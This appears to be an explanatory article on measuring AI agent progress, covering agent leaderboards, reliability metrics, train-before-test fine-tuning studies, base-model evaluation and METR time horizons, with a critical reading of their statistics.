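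The team made 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. Model prices ranged from $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. The team did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, which would have cost about $20,000, and used Claude Sonnet 4 there instead. An average over all the benchmarks would therefore compare Opus 4.1's results on eight benchmarks with other models' results on nine.

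The team compared a specialised harness with a general-purpose one on two benchmarks. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in published research, and in 11 of 12 on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

The team had planned the same comparison for τ-bench. The specialised harness came from the benchmark's official repository and shows the model a few solved examples before each task. While studying transcripts, the team discovered that some of those examples were test tasks, so it discarded the results of runs it had already paid for.

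Cost and accuracy were only loosely related. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. For each benchmark, the team identified the models that were the most accurate for a given budget. Gemini 2.0 Flash was in this group on seven of nine benchmarks, GPT-5 on four, and Claude Opus 4.1 on one of the eight it attempted. When the team counted tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was in the group on three.

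The leaderboard's most surprising result is that higher reasoning effort often did not improve accuracy. The team compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and accuracy was the same or lower at the higher setting in 21 of them. Those 21 include ties, so they don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. Some of the benchmarks are also small. With 50 tasks, as in the airline part of τ-bench, the gap between two scores near 50% has a standard error of up to 10 points, so many of these comparisons could have missed a modest gain. The result is good evidence that more reasoning did not reliably help these models, but much weaker evidence that it harmed them.

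The team also used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Not every obstacle caused the failure, but some of these agents might have succeeded without them. If testers fix such problems between model generations, the resulting rise in scores looks like progress in the models.

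### From one tool call to a long task

In the simplest test of tool use, the model receives a request and a list of functions, and has to make one call by choosing the right function and filling in its arguments. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that leading models excelled at single calls but still struggled with memory and long-horizon reasoning.

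Small differences on single calls can become large ones over a long task. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent completes each with probability p, and any failure ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

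Models that get 95% and 99% of single tool calls right both look close to perfect on a test of single calls, but on a 20-step task where every call must be right, the first would succeed about a third of the time and the second more than four times out of five.

Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives the number of steps that an agent completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p) ≈ 0.69/(1 − p)

If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, an agent that is 98% reliable per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. At 99%, that rises to about 69 steps. Halving the failure rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. This is one reason to measure progress by task length, as the research organisation METR does with its time horizons.

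Real steps aren't independent, however, and agents can recover from mistakes. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that agents made at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. The formula above would count nearly all those successes as failures.

Recovery can be added to the formula. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective success rate per step is

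1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If an agent gets 95% of steps right on the first try and repairs 80% of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 99%. Its success rate on a 20-step task is then 82%, compared with 36% without repairs. Scores on long tasks can therefore improve a great deal while the score on single calls stays the same. In the leaderboard's transcripts, agents that repaired an error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This may be partly because stronger agents make more repairs and easier tasks allow more of them.

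Errors can also cause further errors. Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, found that when a voice agent mishears a customer's name or email address, everything that follows fails. An agent that misunderstands a research question may carry out a long search perfectly and still return the wrong answer.

The formula is also inaccurate when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent completes 99% of steps on half its tasks and 91% on the other half. Its average is 95%, for which the formula gives a 36% success rate over 20 steps. The agent would succeed on 82% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones, or 48% overall.

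The results from Li and colleagues show similar clustering. With expert-written instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 met 85.7% of the requirements for the finished work. If these were independent, it would meet all ten requirements of a task about 21% of the time. On tasks with ten or more requirements, it met every one 40.7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 met 70.0% of requirements, which predicts a rate of 3%, but its actual rate was 6.5%. The same multiplication applies to requirements on a checklist as to steps in a sequence. The gaps between predicted and actual rates are large enough that testers have to run long tasks rather than estimate the results from short ones.

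### Two years of reliability measurements

Rabanser and colleagues tested reliability on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran each of GAIA's 165 questions and the 26 sound airline tasks five times. From fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, they took four dimensions of reliability:

- **Consistency** is high if repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same.
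- **Robustness** is the share of an agent's accuracy that survives when tools fail, data arrive in a different format or someone rephrases the instructions.
- **Predictability** compares the agent's confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after each task, with whether it succeeded.
- **Safety** reflects how often an agent breaks rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

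The overall reliability score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Princeton publishes the scores of all 15 agents. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The last column of this table shows each dimension's correlation with accuracy, calculated from those scores. A correlation of 1 means that the dimension rises in a straight line with accuracy, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

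| Dimension | Lowest agent | Highest agent | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Predictability follows accuracy most closely, but this is partly a result of how the score works. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Imagine an agent that always reports 90% confidence and has accuracy a. The squared gap is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails, so its score is

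1 − [0.01a + 0.81(1 − a)] = 0.19 + 0.8a

As accuracy rose from 16.7% to 80.0%, this agent's score would rise from 0.32 to 0.83, even though the agent still could not distinguish its successes from its failures.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, the chance that an agent reports higher confidence on a task it solved than on one it failed. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. The most accurate of the 15 agents scores only 0.54 across the two benchmarks combined, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which answers to check.

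Consistency does not always rise with accuracy, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, while one with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. An improving agent may therefore become less consistent before it becomes more consistent. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

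An early version of the study had an error in the formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Several readers noticed, and the final version corrects it. Reliability still showed less improvement than accuracy after the correction and the addition of newer models.

Robustness has little room to improve because most agents already cope well with failed tools and changed formats, although rephrased instructions still cause trouble for some. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, which partly explains why reliability has risen slowly. Comparing the slopes of the accuracy and reliability trends can exaggerate how far reliability lags. The GAIA results are harder to explain this way, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Each benchmark used only one harness, and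 a different harness might give different results.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard and τ-bench have changed

Both benchmarks have moved towards longer and more realistic work. The Berkeley project released version 4 of its leaderboard on 17 July 2025, according to its project page, *Gorilla*. The new version added web search and memory tasks. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a third-party copy of the leaderboard, these agentic tasks make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn conversations make up 30%. Two sets of simpler calls and a test of whether a model recognises irrelevant functions count for 10% each.

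A hypothetical model that scores 90% on the three simpler categories, 60% on conversations and 40% on agentic tasks would have a version 4 score of 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 61%. The same model would score 75% on a leaderboard that weighted simple calls and conversations equally and had no agentic tasks. A change of leaderboard version can therefore move a score by more than many new models improve on earlier ones.

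On 26 October 2026, LLM Reference listed 56 models and variants on version 4, with scores from 7.2 to 77.5. The top result dates from April, so a line through the best scores would be flat after that, but the list may lack results for stronger models released since.

The τ-bench series began in 2024 with shop and airline tasks, and Sierra has since added telecom, bank documents and voice. Sierra has also repaired many of the older tasks, so scores from different years may not be comparable. Its paper *𝜏-voice* reports that the best text models, including GPT-5.2, now solve about 85% of tasks in the older subjects on the first attempt.

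The same model, GPT-5.2, did far worse on the bank tasks that Sierra introduced in March 2026, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a collection of documents and apply them in the right order. It solved 25.5% of them on the first attempt, the best score at the time, and 9.3% on all four attempts. Because the same model attempted both sets, the drop shows that the new tasks are harder. When Sierra gave agents the right documents, the best score rose only to about 40%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises Sierra's later results, reports that success on all four attempts has since more than doubled. The best models still fail about 60% of the tasks.

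The voice series keeps the tasks, tools and grader of the text version, so Sierra can plot voice and text scores together. The first paper on it, *τ-Voice*, used 278 tasks and attributed 79–90% of the failures it examined to the agents' own behaviour. Sierra's chart shows the best voice score rising from 30% in August 2025, with an OpenAI model, to 67% in April 2026, with one from xAI. That averages 4.6 points a month, but the gains were uneven. The record rose only 8 points, to 38%, before the xAI model raised it by another 29.

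### What a slope over release dates describes

SkillForgeBench fits a trend to results from many models. Each task comes from a "skill", a set of instructions and supporting files that an expert wrote for a particular kind of work. Li and colleagues test the agent with and without the skill and check the finished work each time. When the agent has the skill, they also check whether it followed the prescribed process. The loose score is the share of requirements met, and the strict score is the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement.

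They plotted the eight models by release date and fitted straight lines, which rise by these amounts in percentage points per month:

| | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work, with the skill | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| Finished work, without the skill | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| Process, with the skill | 2.17 | 2.08 |

Li and colleagues conclude that newer models usually do better, and that release date is more closely tied to how well a model follows the process than to whether it produces the right result. Eight models is a small sample for these conclusions. The slope for strict scores is 1.82 points a month, with a correlation of 0.536. The usual formula gives a 95% range for that slope of about −1.0 to 4.7 points a month, so the data are compatible with no trend. The loose scores are better evidence because their correlations are above 0.68.

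The size of a slope also depends on the height of the scores. The strict slope for finished work is 0.96 without the skill and 1.82 with it. The skill nearly doubled the scores of weak and strong models alike, raising Opus 4.8 from 21.7% to 40.9% and Haiku 4.5 from 6.8% to 12.6%. Li and colleagues emphasise that Opus gained 19.2 points and Haiku only 5.8, but their relative gains were about the same. Multiplying every score by 1.9 also multiplies the slope by 1.9, so the steeper slope need not mean that models are learning to use instructions faster than they are improving on their own.

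The choice of models also matters. Li and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because GPT-5.5 had helped write the tasks, which might have given those models an advantage. This was sensible, but it means the slopes exclude progress by one of the leading developers. The eight models they tested include both large, expensive ones and small, cheap ones.

To see how this can distort a trend, suppose that all models gain 10 points a year and that large models score 20 points more than small ones. An analyst who tests a small model from 2025 and a large one from 2026 will find a gain of 30 points. With the sizes reversed, the analyst will find a loss of 10. In general, if

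score = a + b × date + c × size

then a line fitted to dates alone has the slope

b + c × d

where d is the rate at which the chosen models get larger over time. Here b is 10 and c is 20, while d is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Testing only the leading model at each date reduces this problem, although somebody still has to decide which models to test.

Even a correct value of b would not explain the gain. Later models differ from earlier ones in computing power, training data, practice with tools, ability to reason before answering, and exposure to the benchmark itself. These factors tend to change together, so a plot of scores against dates can't separate their effects.

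An experiment that changes one thing at a time can measure the effect of that change. Li and colleagues measured the effect of the skill by running the same model on the same tasks in the same harness, with and without the skill. Experiments on training are harder to arrange, because outsiders rarely have a developer's intermediate checkpoints. But outsiders can train finished models from different companies on the same examples before testing them, which reduces differences in how much prior training the models have had on that kind of task.

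## Training every model on the same data before testing it

A new model may score higher than an old one because its developer trained it on tasks that resemble the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the model to have seen the actual test tasks. Similarly, a student who has practised on old exam papers will probably outscore an equally able student who has never seen the format, even though neither has seen this year's questions.

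Developers began to describe such practices openly in late 2023. The Qwen team mixed instructions and answers into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The StableLM 2 team rewrote part of its text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixture of text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. These practices aren't cheating, and they may benefit users. But outsiders rarely know how much a developer has used them, so they can't subtract the effect from the model's score.

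Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training every model on the same data before testing it instead. They compare benchmarking to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than trying to ban it.

### The procedure

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The training program compares the model's output with a recorded answer and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the recorded answer becomes more likely. A train-before-test comparison uses fine-tuning as follows:

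1. Choose training examples that resemble the benchmark's tasks, and check that none of them are test tasks.
2. Fix a recipe, including the number of passes through the data and a rule for choosing the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of every model with that data and recipe.
4. Run the benchmark on all the copies under the same conditions and compare their scores.

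In a repeated benchmark, the tester trains every model on the same examples, in the same format and with the same recipe, just before testing it. When a new model comes out, only that model needs training, because the older results remain valid. This shared training holds only the last stage of preparation constant. The models still differ in size, in the text they were pretrained on, and in any similar training their developers gave them earlier.

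The shared training therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the earlier differences. Suppose two models are equally able, but the old one has practised on 1,000 similar tasks and the new one on 100,000. If every tenfold increase in practice adds 10 points to a model's score, the new model leads by 20 points. Training each model on another 200,000 tasks brings the totals to 201,000 and 300,000 and shrinks the lead to 1.7 points. With only 2,000 more tasks each, the totals are 3,000 and 102,000, and the new model still leads by 15 points.

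### Fifty-six models before and after practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. A base model has finished pretraining but has not yet learned to follow instructions or act as an agent. The main tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, and GSM8K, which has maths problems that take several steps. The researchers divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after.

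Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the researchers compared the two groups at equal amounts of pretraining computation. They estimated that amount, C, as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy and r is the score from random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold c, and then rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

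The newer models' advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the advantage was about half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the training, and some that had scored at chance level rose well above it.

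Models might also score equally after fine-tuning because heavy training erases any difference between them, including real ones. To test whether practice alone could produce a gap of this size, the researchers made two sets of copies of the older models and gave only one set some practice. They then gave both sets the full shared training.

| Gap in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer vs older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
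| Newer vs older models, after shared training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Practised vs untouched copies of older models | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same copies, after shared training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The practised copies differed from the others only in their practice, so practice must have caused the gap between them. The shared training then removed this advantage, which the researchers had created themselves. This is good evidence that the procedure corrects for differences in practice, although the training might also hide some real differences.

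Another experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag both have four possible answers per question, and the usual scoring checks which one the model considers the most likely continuation of the text, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions. Switching MMLU to the continuation format nearly eliminated the newer models' lead there. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice.

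Training every model on the same data also reduced the measured progress at equal computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score available for each amount of computation, before and after November 2023, and measured the area between the two curves. Fine-tuning made that area five to six times smaller. A newer model trained with much more computation still scores higher after fine-tuning. The researchers first posted the study in July 2024, before the reasoning models that now lead agent benchmarks, so it can't establish how much of the recent progress in agents comes from practice on the kinds of tasks being tested.

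### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

If developers prepare their models for some benchmarks more than others, the benchmarks will rank the same models differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether equal preparation would bring the rankings closer together. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one separately for 24 benchmarks of language, knowledge and maths, using each benchmark's own training examples. This produced 1,464 tuned models.

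To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ. Two benchmarks agree about a pair of models if both place the same one ahead, and

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Ignoring ties, two typical benchmarks ranked roughly 440 of these pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 220 after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

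The new rankings might have reflected only how well each model responds to fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, using articles and papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to have revealed an order that already existed. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

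Two features of the study probably made agreement easier to find. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the result applies to benchmarks where fine-tuning works. The models also varied greatly in size. After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models trained with more pretraining computation scored higher on it, so much of the agreement may come from large models outperforming small ones. It is unclear whether the method would give a stable order for two leading models of similar size. The study also didn't cover agentic tasks, since none of the 24 benchmarks required a model to act as an agent.

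### Practising on the test questions without the answers

Many benchmarks have no training examples. AIME, for instance, an American maths competition widely used to test reasoning models, has no official training set. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) also object that results depend on which training examples a tester chooses. They fine-tuned one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset.

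They conclude from this that comparisons between models are highly sensitive to the training data. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it used only one model. If a poor dataset lowered every model's score by 16 points, the ranking would stay the same. Testing the objection would require training several models on each dataset and checking whether their order changes. The datasets were also tiny compared with the 600,000 problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. The experiment does show that scores obtained with different training sets don't belong in the same series.

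Wang and Heckel replace the training set with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and the training makes rewarded attempts more likely. They first train the model on a single question whose answer they know, which teaches it the format. Then they train it on the test questions without the answers. The model attempts each question 32 times, the most common answer counts as correct, and the training rewards the attempts that gave it. This can work even if the model is usually wrong. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and its other attempts are spread among many wrong answers, the right answer will normally be the most common.

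The vote can also reinforce a mistake. On a medical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, Wang and Heckel trained one model without the initial worked question. It ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

Training on the test questions could undermine the test, so the researchers trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored almost the same on both halves. The method raised the correlation between model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. For a very small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while fine-tuning on a large dataset took 32 times as long.

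Variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning had a reported average lead of about 27 points over the original. After all the models received the same reinforcement learning, the lead almost disappeared, although one variant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead. Some of the earlier scores came from other papers, so the test conditions before and after this training were not identical. In a similar comparison of Llama models, the base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while a fine-tuned version fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. The fall may reflect the change in test conditions, in which case that change also explains part of the narrowing of the gap.

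The method isn't ready for agents. Wang and Heckel consider it unsuitable for writing code, because agreement between attempts is a poor guide to whether a program is correct, and they leave agents to future work. Software benchmarks have tests that could supply a reward, but using them would mean training the agent on the same tests used to score it.

### Running a base model as an agent

A normal harness is built for models that follow instructions and write tool calls in a set format. A base model has learned only to continue text and often produces malformed commands. Fine-tuning could fix this, but Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* that it adds cost and changes the model under test. Their method, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), leaves the weights unchanged and presents each task as an unfinished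 record of an agent's work.

The record uses headings for the agent's thoughts and tags to mark commands and their results. Its first three steps come from a finished model's run and are the same for every base model on a given task. The base model then continues in the usual agent loop for up to 30 steps. A model that submits without editing any file, or repeats an action, receives one hint. If it does the same thing again, the run ends.

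On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% with this format but only 4% when the record was in JSON, a strict data format. Without the three opening steps, it solved 24%. Qin and colleagues tried longer openings, but some revealed parts of the repair. Comparing base models avoids differences in later training, but it is at least as sensitive to elicitation as comparing finished models.

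ASAP separated six open base models, which solved between 7.1% and 37.7% of SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness, averaged over eight runs. Their order was similar in OpenHands, although Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.0% there, compared with 21.9% in SWE-agent.

### Nine checkpoints of one model

Qin and colleagues also used ASAP to track one of their own models through five stages of pretraining. They tested nine checkpoints, one at the end of each stage and one partway through each of the first four. The first stage used general text. The second added questions, answers and instructions, but no records of agents at work. The third added these records, along with much longer texts.

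The model learned to make valid tool calls before it learned to complete tasks. During the second stage, the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.8% to 97.1%, but at the end of that stage only 36.3% of runs produced a repair that the grader could apply to the code, and 10.2% solved the task. By the end of the third stage, those figures were 63.9% and 27.3%. The model also edited files and tested its changes more often, and got stuck repeating commands less often. On a benchmark of single tool calls, the model would have scored nearly perfectly just before its biggest improvement on whole tasks.

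The third stage added agent records and also increased the length of the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so either change could explain that improvement. An agent's history can easily exceed 8,000 tokens, so the model may have improved because it could keep track of longer runs. Finding out which change helped would take another training run with only one of them. The last two stages brought smaller gains, to 30.0% and then 30.7%.

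Qin and colleagues argue that ASAP detects progress that conventional benchmarks miss. In the later part of the third stage, the ASAP score rose by 4.35 points while the conventional tests' average rose by 0.09, which is a convincing contrast. The corresponding gain in the fourth stage was only 1.10 points and may be noise. With eight runs of 500 tasks and a success rate near 30%, chance variation between runs could give the difference between two checkpoints a standard error of up to 1 point. In the second stage, the conventional tests improved more than ASAP did, by 2.31 points against 0.73, as expected from training on questions and answers.

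### One training recipe for four models

Qin and colleagues then carried out a small train-before-test experiment with agents. They fine-tuned four of the base models with the same 70,000-example recipe and ran them in SWE-agent on all 500 tasks, three times each:

| Model | Base model, ASAP | After shared fine-tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.23% | 37.47% | +3.24 |
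| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% | +2.75 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.38% | 19.60% | +12.22 |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.12% | 18.70% | +11.58 |

The models ranked in the same order after the shared training, but the gaps between them changed. Qwen3.5-9B's lead over Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the previous generation, fell from 14.5 points to 5. The weaker models gained most, as they had in the study of 56 base models. About two thirds of the newer model's original lead may have come from better preparation for this kind of work.

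The experiment can't confirm that reading, because it tested the base and fine-tuned models under different protocols. The base models ran in ASAP, which gave them three opening steps from a stronger model and a hint when they got stuck, while the fine-tuned models ran in the ordinary harness. ASAP may have helped some models more than others. Running the fine-tuned models in ASAP as well would show how much of the change came from the training.

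Even the matching order is modest evidence. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect match would happen by luck one time in 24. The bottom two were nearly tied in both tests, and if their order is ignored, the chance is one in 12. Qin and colleagues claim only a consistency check, and they don't present ASAP as a full predictor of how a model will perform after further training.

Their comparison of base and finished models supports this caution. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 base model led the Qwen3.5-35B base model by 3.5 points. The finished versions, which each developer trained in its own way, scored 74.0% and 49.4%, respectively. These protocols differed too, but the increase in the lead from 3.5 to 24.6 points suggests that much of the gap between the finished models arose after pretraining.

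### Keeping the model fixed and changing the data

A training example for an agent is usually the record of a whole run. To reuse a collection of these records for years, testers need to put them in a format that every model can learn and make sure they don't overlap with the benchmark.

Checking for overlap between training and test tasks takes some work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench and two parts of τ²-bench, for a total of almost 5 million possible pairs. The researchers searched for identical passages and near-duplicates, and also compared the meaning of the tasks, since the same task can be worded differently. A tester who wants to keep using old training data has to repeat the check whenever a benchmark adds tasks.

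*OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reverses train-before-test. The researchers keep the base model and training recipe fixed and vary the data, so that a difference in scores measures the value of the data. They compared more than 120 datasets in over 600 training runs, using three base models and 22 benchmarks. The datasets cover conversation, maths, code and science, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

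Because the project trained several models on the same datasets, its results can also serve as a comparison of models. A dataset called AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled gave the best maths results for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B:

| | Maths, before | Maths, after | Code, before | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 | 77.4 | 50.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 16.0 | 74.5 | 29.1 | 64.0 |

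Qwen's lead fell from 23.7 to 2.9 points in maths and from 21.1 to 4.7 in code. This matches the pattern in the earlier studies, but it covers only two models and one unusually effective dataset.

The project also traced the sources of the leading datasets and found that many reuse the same material. Some contain test questions. Big-Math-RL-Verified, for example, includes the benchmark Omni-MATH, and DeepCoder-Preview includes a version of LiveCodeBench. Researchers who build new datasets from these can pass on the test questions without knowing it. Training every model on such a dataset would treat the models equally, but the benchmark would then partly measure how well each one memorises.

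### Predicting when a skill will appear

Small models often score no better than guessing on a difficult test, and scores suddenly begin to rise only with larger models. Researchers call this emergence. It makes forecasting hard, because chance-level scores don't show how much larger a model must be to do better. Fine-tuning can bring out the skill in smaller models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this by testing the older models repeatedly as they trained on more and more multiple-choice questions. Each time, they estimated the threshold at which MMLU scores begin to rise above guessing. The table gives it as the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining:

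| Training examples | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the threshold was 23 times lower. In the Pythia family of open models, it moved from the 6.9-billion-parameter version to the 410-million-parameter version. Accuracy also became easier to predict. A linear fit of accuracy against the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation in accuracy without fine-tuning and 95% with it.

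A forecaster can therefore fine-tune a range of small models, draw a line through their scores, and extend it to a larger model that will receive the same fine-tuning. Predicting when a model will have the skill without fine-tuning is harder, because the forecaster has to estimate the threshold for several amounts of training data and extrapolate to zero. In the table, the threshold doubles when the training data falls from 64,000 to 16,000 examples, increases fivefold from 16,000 to 6,400, and roughly doubles again from 6,400 to zero. Several curves could fit the three points above zero and give quite different thresholds at zero, so the forecaster needs to check the prediction against larger models whose scores are already known.

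### Limits of shared training

The method requires permission to train the models. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't easily allow this, and they blame the providers. A train-before-test series will therefore consist mostly of models with public weights. Even if it shows that practice explains much of their progress, the leading commercial agents could have improved for other reasons.

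Training data also become outdated. *OpenDataArena* trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on datasets from different periods and found that the average maths score rose from around 35 for those released in 2023 to about 56 for those from the third quarter of 2025. A benchmark series that kept its 2023 data would therefore train each new model on increasingly outdated material. Switching to better data would raise scores even if the models stayed the same, so the tester would have to retrain some older models on the new data to make scores from before and after the switch comparable.

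Many datasets contain answers written by stronger models, and a model trained on them can learn new abilities along with the format. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was trained on such answers, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this is why it kept its lead after every model had received the same reinforcement learning. If the shared data consist of excellent demonstrations, a weak model may catch up by learning new abilities from them. A leading model might gain nothing, or get worse by imitating work below its own standard. The gap would narrow in both cases, and the tester could easily mistake this for the removal of an unfair advantage.

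Training every model the same way isn't necessarily fair either, because a learning rate that suits one model may be too high for another. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried three learning rates for every model and kept the best result on a separate set of questions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) raises a larger concern. Recent models tend to be trained on more text for their size than older ones were. If that makes them respond less to fine-tuning, a shared recipe could make progress look slower than it is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked that their settings did not favour the older models, but a tester would need to repeat that check for agents.

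The most basic objection is that fine-tuning changes the model being measured, and nobody who uses the finished agent will use the tester's retrained copy. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend direct tests for judging whether a model is ready to use and shared training for judging its potential. This works well for multiple-choice exams, because few people care whether a model is good at choosing between four options. The distinction is harder to make for agents, because knowing how to search a large codebase or what to do when a command fails comes partly from practice and is also much of what makes an agent useful. Giving every model the same practice could remove real progress from the trend along with the effects of test preparation.

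A tester can run every model in the same harness both before and after the shared training, instead of choosing one. If newer models lead only before the training, their lead probably came from preparation that the older models could also have received. If they still lead afterwards, the shared examples were not enough for the older models to catch up.

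## Time horizons as a measure of progress

A benchmark percentage depends on which tasks the benchmark contains, and it can't rise once a model solves them all. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead estimates how long a task can be, measured in a skilled human's working time, before an agent's chance of completing it falls to one half. This is the agent's 50% time horizon, and it can keep growing as long as METR can find longer tasks.

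A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

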